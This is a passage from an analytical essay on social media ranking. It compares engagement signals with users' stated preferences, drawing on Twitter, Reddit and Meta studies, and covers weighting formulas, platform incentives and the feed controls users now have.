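| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility from one political side to the other | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like these (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like these (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If users' averages follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 68th, and a shift of −0.18 is like moving from the 50th to the 43rd.

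Users liked the engagement timeline slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less. These results don't fit very well with the common complaint that feeds are full of things nobody wants. Still, 0.06 is a tiny gain for a ranking that made people spend more time on the site in Twitter's own experiments. The chronological timeline is hard to beat, though, because it contains only accounts that people have chosen to follow, so it already reflects a kind of stated preference.

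Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets by people's answers. They scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and a "no" as −1, then kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This selection was happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the engagement timeline, and it contained less hostility between political sides.

However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing readers fewer attacks on their own side. The timeline based on what readers said they wanted had about as many attacks on the other side as the engagement timeline, and fewer tweets by people on that side. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the timelines.

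How ties were broken mattered a lot. With twenty tweets and three possible answers, at least seven tweets must get the same answer. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile to the other side, instead of at random, people saw much less hostile content without seeing more from their own side. Readers still rated every tweet in this version at least as high as any tweet it left out. So even a feed that strictly follows users' answers can leave much of the selection to whoever writes the tie-breaking rule.

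The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets, and Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce among them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and X's ranking has changed a lot since 2023.

The result for people's own political side may not hold for other kinds of groups either. Milli and colleagues contrast it with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own group by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced it. The results may differ because many people are uncomfortable about favouring their own race but see nothing wrong with favouring their own party.

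### What young adults chose for somebody else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in their ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but had not engaged with them any more than with low-quality ones.

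Kim and colleagues counted people as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news despite giving that type of post one coin or none. Of the 38 people who reached that stage, 34 had a gap. This threshold was easy to meet. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a person with almost no preference could easily count. The researchers excluded the four people without a gap because they wanted to learn how people make sense of having one. Others dropped out before the interviews, leaving a final sample of 20.

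In the interviews, each of the 20 participants chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that user from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about 0.67 standard deviations. Participants seem to have ranked many high-engagement posts low. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a goal, and five mentioned entertainment.

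These feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas ranking by the Twitter users' answers had reduced the number of tweets from the other political side. Part of the difference is that the pool of posts was deliberately mixed. Participants were also deciding what somebody else should see, and people may be more even-handed when choosing for others.

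Another reason is that participants were building a whole feed. One placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. Somebody who rates posts one at a time can't ask for this mix. Suppose a reader gives posts from their own side 7 out of 10 and posts from the other side 5, but would like a feed with some of both. Even if those ratings are honest, a recommender that ranks by them will show only the reader's own side until it runs out of those posts.

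Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable.

### What it costs to move away from engagement on Reddit

Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated how much engagement a platform would lose by ranking for quality as well as engagement. Moehring studied Reddit's largest politics community, where people share and discuss news articles, and measured engagement by the number of comments and quality by outside organisations' ratings of each publisher's credibility. These ratings don't show what Reddit's users say they want.

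Posts near the top of a page get more comments partly because more people see them and partly because they were more interesting to begin with. To separate these effects, Moehring used Reddit's ranking code, which the company kept public until 2017. The code ordered posts by a score that rose with votes and fell with age. When two posts had nearly the same score, their order was close to random, so comparing such pairs shows the effect of position. Moving from second place to first raised comments by 43.6 percent. Moehring then combined these estimates with the comment histories of very active users to simulate other ways of ordering the top 25 posts.

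Just over half of these users preferred to comment on articles from more credible publishers, and the rest preferred less credible ones. If Reddit ranked posts to maximise each person's comments, the first group would keep engaging mostly with credible publishers, while the second would see and discuss even more articles from less credible ones.

Ranking for engagement with credible publishers alone would reduce total comments by 5.0 percent. A compromise would reduce them by 2.0 percent and raise the credible publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points, which is over half of the possible gain. At least in this simulation, a platform could therefore achieve the first half of the gain while losing fewer comments than it would in achieving the rest. The simulation doesn't account for people changing what they post in response to the new ranking, and it can't distinguish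 people who comment because they value an article from people who comment because it annoys them.

Differences between users matter as much as the average trade-off. A weight on credibility that suits half of this community could frustrate the other half. Moehring suggests that platforms could let users adjust the weights themselves, but leaves open which weights they would choose.

### Why survey answers can disappoint

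Users' stated preferences are not always calmer or better informed than their clicks, though platforms have often hoped they would be. According to Cunningham, when platforms ask users directly about sensitive content such as hyper-partisan politics, users are often fairly positive about it. In Cunningham's experience, the answers to most survey questions also correlate highly with engagement, and often negatively with objective measures of quality. For example, people often rate misinformation as "informative".

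A person who calls a false story informative probably wants to learn something true and believes that they have. The two young adults who wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't recognise trustworthy outlets were in a similar position. In both cases, a general wish conflicts with a judgement about a particular post, and the wish and the judgement are both stated preferences. A platform that collects only ratings of posts won't learn about the general wish.

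Different wordings get different answers partly because they measure different things. The answer to "Do you want to see more of this?" is a prediction about oneself, the answer to "Was this worth your time?" is a judgment of the past few minutes, and the answer to "Is this good for the world?" is a moral opinion. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the other two about the same video.

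People may also answer as the person they would like to be, asking for documentaries they never watch. Others give the answer that sounds respectable. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by avoiding labels such as "divisive content" in the survey and by having people curate for an imaginary user. But what someone picks for an imaginary 18-year-old may reveal little about what they want to watch themselves.

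Survey answers can also be less reflective than they seem. The Twitter users rated about twenty tweets, with several questions on each, in a paid half-hour survey, and they may have put about as much thought into some answers as they put into a click.

### How much depends on the weight

The evidence so far is mixed, so it helps to ask how much the size of the gap matters. Cunningham models the properties of posts with a joint normal distribution, in which each property follows a bell curve and any two can be correlated. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between predicted engagement and stated preference, with both on the same scale. Suppose ranking purely by stated preference raises the average stated-preference score of the posts a person sees by $G$ over a random selection. Ranking purely by engagement then raises it by $\rho G$, and weighting both equally raises it by $G\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$.

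| Correlation $\rho$ | Share of $G$ from engagement alone | Share of $G$ from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 77% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% |

If the platform ignored users' answers, they would still get most of what they say they want at a correlation of 0.8, but would lose four fifths of the possible gain at 0.2. Weighting engagement and stated preferences equally does fairly well in every row and, because the formula is symmetric, keeps the same share of the possible gain in engagement. This fits Moehring's finding that a compromise can involve little loss.

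Cunningham's remark that survey answers are highly correlated with engagement suggests a correlation near the top of the table. The Twitter audit suggests a lower one, since the engagement ranking hardly did better than recency at giving people what they said they wanted. The correlation probably differs by subject. It may well be high for jokes and pictures, which people can judge at a glance, and it may even be negative for political tweets.

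### Which preference has more authority?

Suppose a woman asks her social network to show her fewer political fights but reads every one that still appears. The platform has to decide whether her request or her reading better shows what she wants.

One reason to favor a user's written request over her clicks is that a click shows only that, at that moment, she would rather read a post than scroll past it. Opening a fight doesn't show that she is glad it was there or that she wanted to spend the evening this way, because the feed never offered her that choice. When she wrote the request, she could think about the whole evening and how she tends to feel afterwards.

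Kleinberg and colleagues take this side by treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. But this is an assumption of their model, and the result that maximum engagement leaves the user with nothing depends on it. Suppose each unwanted item gives the user a little pleasure, worth $b$. It then lowers the user's utility by $W-b$ instead of $W$. In the earlier example, where moreishness lengthened a session from five items to ten, the user's utility was 5. It would be 7.5 with $b=0.5$ and 10 with $b=1$, in which case the longer session would do no harm.

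A lot depends on whether impulsive enjoyment counts, and it would be strange to say it never does. People laugh at a joke before deciding whether they approve of it. They can also be a bit snobbish when they reflect on what they want, and might ask for lectures on a night when they need a rest.

The argument for relying on behaviour starts from doubts about what people say they want. Milli and colleagues note that economists usually trust revealed preferences more than stated ones, because stated preferences may not predict what people do and people may adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. Watching a video also requires people to give up at least some time, which stating a preference does not. Cunningham adds that engineers often see any judgement of quality as paternalistic, since users have already shown what they like. Long-run evidence also supports relying on behaviour. In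 experiments that Cunningham summarises, people with engagement-ranked feeds were typically 1 to 9 percent more active, measured in daily users, than people with chronological feeds. If coming back is a considered decision, as it is in the model, they must be getting something they value.

Engagement is an imperfect measure of what people want because it depends on the app's design. Suppose a platform turns on autoplay and people start watching two more videos a night. Their wishes presumably didn't change overnight, so they can't have been watching exactly as much as they wanted both before and after. The platform can also influence survey answers, because it writes the questions. Requests that users make unprompted, in their own words, are harder for the platform to influence.

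Both actions and stated preferences can also be deliberate or impulsive. People can follow an account, save an article for later or pay for a subscription after careful thought, and they can tap "not interested" in a moment of irritation. It would make more sense to ask how deliberate an action was than whether it involved words.

A third view is that what is good for people can differ from both what they click on and what they say they want. A teenager might watch every video about extreme dieting and also ask for more, but hardly anyone would conclude that the videos were good for her. Kim and colleagues concede that people's true preferences may be impossible to determine. The third view is plausible but dangerous as a guide to action. If neither clicks nor requests settle what is good for someone, another person has to judge, and almost any interference with an adult's feed could be defended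 this way.

It helps to separate mistakes about facts from differences in values. A reader who finds a false story informative wants accurate information, and a weight on credibility, like the one Moehring simulated, would help them get it. A reader who enjoys hostile tweets about the other party may not be mistaken about anything. Any good reasons to show fewer such tweets mostly concern the effects on other people.

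When an adult's considered request conflicts with their clicks, the request seems to deserve more weight, because it can reflect things a click can't and the platform has less influence over it. This argument is weaker when the request is vague, old, or a hurried answer to someone else's question. Engagement can still help choose among the many items that fit a request.

A platform could test how serious a request is instead of guessing. A woman who asked for fewer political fights could have two weeks of a feed that follows her request and two weeks of one that doesn't, then choose between them. If she keeps the calmer feed, her words and behaviour agree. If she chooses the other one, her request was probably more of an aspiration, and she should be free to drop it.

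## What is the case for leaving the decision to platforms?

Only the platform could run the two-week test for the woman who asked for fewer political fights, and that is a large part of the case for letting platforms decide. Platforms have records of what people do, can try a new weight on a small share of users before applying it to everyone, and lose users if they choose badly. They already put weight on quality scores and survey answers, partly because doing so can raise retention, so they have a selfish reason to give people what they ask for when it also makes them come back.

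### What platforms learn from their tests

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 experiments a year, and sometimes more, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 people from 15 platforms and four universities. A regulator or users' group that took over setting the ranking weights would have to get nearly all of this evidence from the platform or start without any.

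Most of these tests are short, but this worried the participants less than the YouTube and Facebook cases might suggest. They agreed that few changes help in the short run but hurt in the long run, and that published accounts exaggerate such reversals because reversals make better stories. In 95 percent of 200 Netflix tests, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months.

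Short tests seem to be reliable for most of what platforms do and least reliable for changes of the kind at issue here. Changes to content quality signals have been named as one of the main exceptions. When Facebook filtered its notifications to send people only the relevant ones, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. When Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately made its results less relevant in an experiment, users put more effort into refining their searches at first, then gradually came back less often.

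Simple alternatives to the platforms' ranking can also work less well than expected. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The chronological feed removed the usual ranking's quality terms along with its engagement terms.

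### How a survey becomes a ranking signal

Facebook has long asked users about their feeds. Zhang and Chen (2016) wrote in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that the company surveyed tens of thousands of people a day, asking them to rate each story from one to five stars by how much they wanted to see it. But no platform can ask every user about every item, so it has to use a few answers to make predictions for all its users.

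Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for short videos. Every day the software picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers correct for some kinds of people answering more often than others, reduce each answer to a yes or a no, and use the results to train a small model that estimates the probability that a given user would be satisfied with a given video. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low estimate move down somewhat.

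The small model takes the main ranker's predictions, such as the chance of a like, as inputs, so the survey partly shows which kinds of engagement to trust. If people tend to say yes to videos they were likely to share and no to videos they were likely to argue about in the comments, the model will count predicted shares in a video's favour and predicted arguments against it.

Even weak predictions of users' answers can improve a feed, because a recommender has thousands of candidates to choose from. The correlation of about 0.2 that one platform reported between predicted and real answers means the predictions account for only 4 percent of the variation in answers. Suppose predictions and answers both follow bell curves, and the feed consists of the 1 percent of candidates with the highest predictions. These candidates average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in prediction, so their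 real answers average about $0.2\times2.67\approx0.53$ standard deviations above the mean. This gain is a fifth of what a perfect model would achieve, but it is equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 70th. In practice the gain is smaller because the prediction is one of many terms in the ranking.

Several platforms have found that such predictions help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also describe a model that predicted dislikes from small signals, such as a tap on the X in a post's corner. Although people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones, ranking with the model raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 percent and "helps to understand political issues"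 answers by 3.9 percent, and cut viral inflammatory posts by 8 to 10 percent. At TikTok, Wu and Xiong (2024), in *USM*, used predicted survey answers to limit unpleasant experiences, which they said could harm users' well-being and drive them away.

Meta tested its interest model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. The change in ratings is less surprising, because Meta's engineers had trained the model to predict answers to the same survey. The rise in engagement is better evidence for the platforms' case, since it suggests that people can get more of what they say they want without using the app less. Meta also reports that every deployed use of the model improved retention, but doesn't say by how much.

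### Retentive Relevance

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, a second group at Meta, looked for a survey question that predicts whether people come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, they asked people right after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries around the turn of 2025. Similar numbers of people answered either the interest question or a question about whether the video was worth their time.

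The first test used recorded data. A model used each person's activity that day and over the past 28 days, along with other facts about them and the video, to predict whether they would watch videos again the next day. Its predictions were right 78 percent of the time. Adding the person's answer to the new question raised this to 83 percent, while adding either of the other two answers made no significant difference. Among people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73 to 76 percent.

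For the live test, the researchers trained a simple model to predict $p$, the probability that a person would call themselves likely to return for a given video. They then adjusted the ranking score:

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } p>0.76\\ -\beta\,(0.38-p) & \text{if } p<0.38\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Meta chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which play the part of the trade-off weight. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a video with $p=0.18$ would lose 0.1 points. Videos with $p=0.40$ and $p=0.75$ are treated alike, because the researchers wanted to leave the ranking alone where the model was unsure. These were the results after 14 days:

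| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skipped videos | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The gain in sessions is tiny. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would make one extra visit every eleven months, though a billion such people would make three million extra visits a day. Complaints fell by much more than sessions rose. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test can't establish any long-run value to users.

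The question is an odd measure of what people want, because users answer it by predicting their own behaviour. Someone who is trying to give up videos of street fights, but expects to fail, should honestly answer "very likely", and the platform would then show that person more of them. People who are happy with their habits want what they predict they will do, so the question may still work well for most users. But it will tend to go wrong for the people whose behaviour differs most from what they want.

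The two Meta projects also produced results that seem to conflict. Answers to the interest question didn't help predict who would return the next day, yet ranking videos by predicted answers to nearly the same question raised retention. One answer about one video is weak evidence of whether someone will return, but slightly better choices across many videos could still raise retention. A platform that dropped every survey whose answers didn't help predict return visits might therefore discard useful ones.

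Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no clear public evidence that item-level surveys help retention, although several platforms had told them privately that some of their own surveys predicted it. Meta's two reports have since provided such evidence, but Meta benefits from the conclusion, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures.

### The Facebook feed study

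Questions about single videos don't capture what people think of a platform after months of using it. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, announced an experiment on Facebook's feed that would ask people about this longer-term experience. They had spent two years planning it with Meta employees and researchers from several universities. WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better* describes the design.

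For three months, paid volunteers would repeatedly answer a survey about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends online or getting useful advice. The researchers would model how the answers depended on what had been in each person's feed. They would then repeat the experiment with posts that the model predicted would lead to better answers over time. If this method worked, a platform could in principle rank posts for any survey measure.

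The contract guaranteed that the academics could publish a scientific paper, which Meta could delay only for legitimate privacy and confidentiality reasons. It also allowed them to disclose why if the project was halted. They planned to start in 2023, but no results appear to be public. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate experiment in which changes to ranking reduced polarization without lowering engagement.

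Stray and Hadfield argued that only an experiment on a live platform could test their idea, and that they couldn't have designed it without Meta's engineers. This is one point in favor of leaving the decision to platforms. The project also shows how much outsiders depend on a company's goodwill, since either side could have derailed it at any point.

### How a platform should choose its weights

Even a platform that wanted only to serve its users would need to know how much weight each signal deserves. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work this out for a simple case, in which two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed. One producer's item is worth more to the user than the other's, where worth means how the user would value the item on reflection. The platform can't see that, so it predicts several behaviours and adds up the weighted predictions.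 For behaviour $j$ and item $i$, the prediction is

$$y_j(i)=v(i)+b_j(i)+\xi_j(i)+e_j(i)$$

Here $v$ is the item's true value, $b_j$ is a bias (people click on some things they don't value), $\xi_j$ is random error in the prediction, and $e_j$ is whatever the producer does to provoke the behaviour, such as writing a misleading headline. Three properties of a behaviour matter. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to engage in the behaviour with the better of two items than with the worse, before any error or manipulation. Noisiness is the variance of the prediction error. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to manipulate the behaviour.

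Milli, Pierson and Garg prove that the weights most likely to put the better item first are proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance:

$$w_j^*\propto\frac{\mathrm{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose a predicted survey answer has a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.4, while a predicted click has 0.1 for both. The formula gives the click a weight of $0.1/0.01=10$ and the survey answer a weight of only $0.4/0.16=2.5$, even though the survey answer is four times as faithful.

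| Weights (survey answer : click) | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| Survey answer only | 76% |
| 4 : 1, in proportion to faithfulness | 77% |
| 1 : 1 | 80% |
| 1 : 4, the best weights | 84% |

A platform may therefore put a low weight on stated preferences because it predicts users' survey answers poorly, not because it is ignoring its users. If more survey data halved the standard deviation of the error to 0.2, the best weight on the survey answer would quadruple and the two signals would count equally. Probably the best technical argument for leaving weights to platforms is that the right weights depend on how accurate their models are, and platforms are constantly replacing those models.

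Surprisingly, a behaviour's strategy-robustness, meaning how hard it is to manipulate, makes no difference to the weights that are best for users. In the model, manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they put the same effort into it and their efforts cancel out. The better item is as likely to rank first as it would be without manipulation. Producers, unlike users, are better off when the weight is on behaviours that are hard to manipulate, because they waste less effort. But the model assumes that manipulation leaves an item's value unchanged. When political parties make their posts angrier to get more comments, the posts themselves change, and readers may be worse off whichever party's posts rank first.

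The researchers also tried the formula on data about some 70 million links shared on Facebook, using the six reactions people could give a post in 2017. They treated a "love" as a sign of full value and valued the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. For each month, they calculated weights and used them to rank the next month's most-viewed links. By this measure, the formula's weights produced more value than weights based on faithfulness alone or Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every emoji as five likes. The top-ranked links also included less misinformation and came from better sources, although the formula wasn't designed for either.

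This was a re-ranking of old data, and a "love" is still a form of engagement. Milli, Pierson and Garg chose the "love" as an illustration and note that a platform could use surveys instead. They advise people who set weights to compare behaviours on all three properties before testing, because there are too many combinations to test them all. They also suggest monitoring measures such as misinformation and source quality, since weights that favour bad material probably encourage producers to make more of it.

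The formula can't produce weights without a definition of value. Once somebody has defined value, a platform may be the best party to estimate faithfulness and error, but that doesn't make it the right party to choose between loves, survey answers and next-day returns as the definition.

### When a stated preference would lower retention

The examples so far mostly involve stated preferences that are good for the platform. Bakhshi and colleagues illustrate why when they criticise earlier surveys for "lacking the forward-looking perspective required to optimize for retention". By that standard, a survey fails if it shows what people want but doesn't predict whether they will return.

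Even if what is good for users is usually good for the platform, a platform that launched only changes that raised retention could still reject many changes that users want. Suppose the effects of possible ranking changes on satisfaction and on retention both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of $r$. Of the changes that make users more satisfied, the share that lowers retention is then $\arccos(r)/\pi$. The platform would reject a fifth of these changes if the correlation were 0.8, and a third if it were 0.5. Nobody has published the real correlation.

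Platforms sometimes accept such trades. In 2018, Facebook accepted a fall in time spent. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that estimates of long-run effects are only one of several inputs to a launch decision. But Zuckerberg was reluctant in 2020 to lower the metric for meaningful interactions, and the TikTok document weighed safety against measuring daily users. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that some of their survey models didn't predict retention. What the platforms did with those models isn't public, and it would be better evidence about whether to trust them than another success would.

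A platform's staff also disagree with one another. *Internal Fractures* (Christin, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) finds three kinds of justification for decisions in Meta's public materials: engagement, public debate and well-being. Leaving the decision to Meta therefore means accepting whichever view prevails inside the company. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often tie employees' performance metrics and incentives closely to engagement. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that engagement terms had always dominated the ranking and still did, eight years after Facebook described its star ratings.

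### Advertising revenue

Most social networks earn money by showing ads. An ad can earn as much during an hour that a person later regrets as during one they were glad of, so the platform has a reason to want both kinds of use.

The usual reply is that a platform wants people to keep coming back for years, and people who regret the time they spend there eventually leave. Advertisers can also object to what appears beside their ads. Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers among the reasons platforms care about quality, along with regulators, app stores, the press and ethics. Both replies have some force, but advertisers mostly object to content that embarrasses them, so they have little reason to object to a harmless video that keeps someone up until two in the morning.

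Experiments on ads also suggest that users can react slowly. When the music service Pandora varied how many ads people heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A company that relied on the early figures would badly underestimate what the extra ads cost it. Charging for subscriptions would reduce a platform's incentive to keep people on the service longer, but it would still want them to renew, so it would not welcome user requests that lower retention.

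### Can users leave?

If people could easily switch to a better feed, platforms would have to do more than keep theirs bearable. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show that they are getting what they would choose. Someone may dislike a social network's ranking but stay because their friends or customers are there.

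The model by Kleinberg and colleagues can show how much competition matters. In the earlier example, the platform could add up to ten unwanted items before the user quit. If a good rival raised the value of the user's alternative from 1 to 2 per item, that limit would fall to 2.5. The user would still gain nothing by choosing the platform over the alternative, but the alternative would be better and the user would waste much less time.

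Economists who doubt that competition is weak can point out that many people have several apps on their phones and can shift their time between them without closing an account. Platforms notice when that happens. But switching helps users only if the other app ranks content differently. Competition for time can also make things worse, because a platform that drops the videos people find hardest to stop watching may lose users to one that still shows them.

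Departures are also an unreliable measure of what users want, because they don't reflect the dissatisfaction of people who stay. A change that slightly annoys 90 people who can't easily leave and delights five who were about to go will raise retention. Companies with captive customers commonly have this incentive to please the customers who are about to leave rather than the average customer. A longer A/B test wouldn't fix the problem, because the 90 would still be there at the end.

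### Secrecy

The argument that platforms know best would be easier to accept if platforms shared what they know. Stray told Hendrix that companies don't discuss these findings with each other because the findings are trade secrets, and that academics can't run the experiments themselves. Smaller platforms may therefore repeat mistakes that larger ones made years ago. Two platforms besides Facebook revealed at the workshop that they had also changed how they rank political and health posts, but the organisers couldn't name them.

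Platforms have reasons to keep their ranking weights secret. Rivals could copy their work, and producers who know the weights can write posts to exploit them. Published descriptions also go out of date quickly, since, as Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* notes, the models and their inputs "change frequently". X has published its weights, which weakens the claim that secrecy is necessary, though it has had to deal with people writing posts just to get replies. Even a platform that keeps its weights secret could report how much a survey signal changed satisfaction and retention.

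Platforms also argue that ranking is their own protected speech, but that is a claim about their rights and doesn't show that they choose well. A platform could show that it chooses well by publishing a test in which a change gave people more of what they asked for but lowered retention, and explaining why it did or didn't launch the change.

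## Do the controls that users have now change their feeds?

Users can't change the weights a platform has chosen, but they can object to the results. Meta's *User Control*, a list the company updated in March 2026, includes about a dozen ways to shape a feed, not counting muting and blocking. Some of these tools remove posts outright, but most only give the ranking model more information, and the platform decides how much that information counts.

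### What each control does to the ranking

A keyword filter is the simplest control. Someone who adds "steak" to the Hidden Words list on Meta's apps stops getting suggested posts with that word in the caption or hashtags, however high they would have scored. TikTok's Smart Keyword Filters are also meant to catch related words, so filtering "remodeling" can block "renovation" too, according to AI Directory. A keyword filter still lets through a video of a steak if the caption doesn't mention it.

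"Not interested" buttons work by changing posts' ranking scores. Facebook introduced its version in October 2022 as "Show more" and "Show less", and later renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). In Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022), engineers explain that pressing "Show less" lowers the score of that post and of similar ones. Deciding which posts count as similar is hard. Someone who presses the button on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars.

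Meta's model turns the person's profile and recent activity into one set of numbers and the post into another, and uses both to predict which button the person would press. People might press these buttons once a month but like posts every day, so the engineers first trained the model on engagement tasks, such as predicting likes, and then used the button presses to adjust it to what people say they don't want.

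In the code X published in August 2026, "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, which users cannot change. Pressing "not interested" can only lead the model to predict a higher chance that the same user will reject similar posts. The effect of a press depends on how much the model raises that chance. The post in the earlier example had a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, which together earn it 0.1 points. If the model raises the chance of "not interested" from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the post's score falls from about 0.057 to 0.014, and it may still appear. If the model raises the chance to 1 percent, the score falls to −0.33, and the post is unlikely to appear.

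Other tools let users adjust topics. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists the subjects Instagram has inferred a person likes and lets them remove some and add others. Instagram explains, in a statement reposted by the Civic Tech Field Guide, that language models can now describe clusters of content in ordinary words. TikTok's "Manage Topics" has sliders for seeing more or less of a subject, but TikTok says they don't eliminate it entirely (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*).

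A reset makes the recommender start learning about a person afresh. Instagram's recommender then personalises the feed again based on what the person does next. Users can't easily check whether a reset has worked. If New York's allegations against TikTok are right, thousands of people believed its reset worked when it did nothing.

### Written requests

The newest controls let users make requests in their own words. Meta began in February 2026 with its social network Threads, where people could ask for more or less of something in a public post starting with "Dear Algo". According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request adjusts the feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* reports that a later version, "Your Algo", keeps the request private and lets the user set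 it to last one, three or seven days.

Facebook followed on 13 October with its own "Your Algorithm", which covers both the main feed and short videos. Users can add or remove topics or describe what they want to a chatbot. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask a follow-up question after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". The answer could show whether a user who pressed "Not interested" objected to the person who posted or to the topic. In an announcement quoted in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026), Meta promises that recommendations will adapt "within the same session".

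According to Trattner, Meta also says that it combines these instructions with existing signals. In the earlier formula, the user supplies the request $r$, but Meta sets the trade-off weight $w$. A user who asks for fewer celebrity videos can't tell how much weight Meta gives the request. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that when Dear Algo came out, Meta didn't disclose how it weighs requests against other signals. None of these tools lets users set the trade-off weight.

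Platforms have a reason to limit how much a complaint counts, because some people use complaints to manipulate what others see. Meta uses button presses to improve feeds for people who have never touched the buttons, and other platforms use negative feedback to find low-quality posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed tweets to help their own accounts or causes, and say that some platforms cap or adjust such signals in response. This justifies limiting a user's influence over other people's feeds, but is a much weaker reason to limit the effect of a press on that user's own feed.

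### Few people use the controls

On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use these controls, partly because of how the platforms design them. One platform increased use of a control up to tenfold by making it easier to find. On TikTok, people have to open the share menu or press and hold a video to find "Not Interested".

Many people don't know the buttons exist. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44 percent were unaware of its "Not interested" button (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*). Of those who knew about it, 82.8 percent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. That is about 46 percent of everyone surveyed, far more than the few percent in platforms' figures. The figures may differ because the survey counted anyone who had ever pressed the button, while platforms probably count use over a shorter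 period. Respondents may also have overstated their use.

Written requests could raise or lower these numbers. Trattner thinks such requests make control easier because, instead of searching through settings, a person can ask in one sentence for fewer disaster videos without losing their local paper. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe worried that if few people will press a button, even fewer may write a sentence. Facebook's follow-up questions might help, since they reach people who have already decided to complain.

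### What happens when the default changes

The effect of a control can depend heavily on its default setting. When Meta built a control for hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent of people hid the counts if they had to choose to, but 35 percent left them hidden if that was the default. These figures come from a 2021 internal Meta document that came out through a lawsuit by Massachusetts and that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

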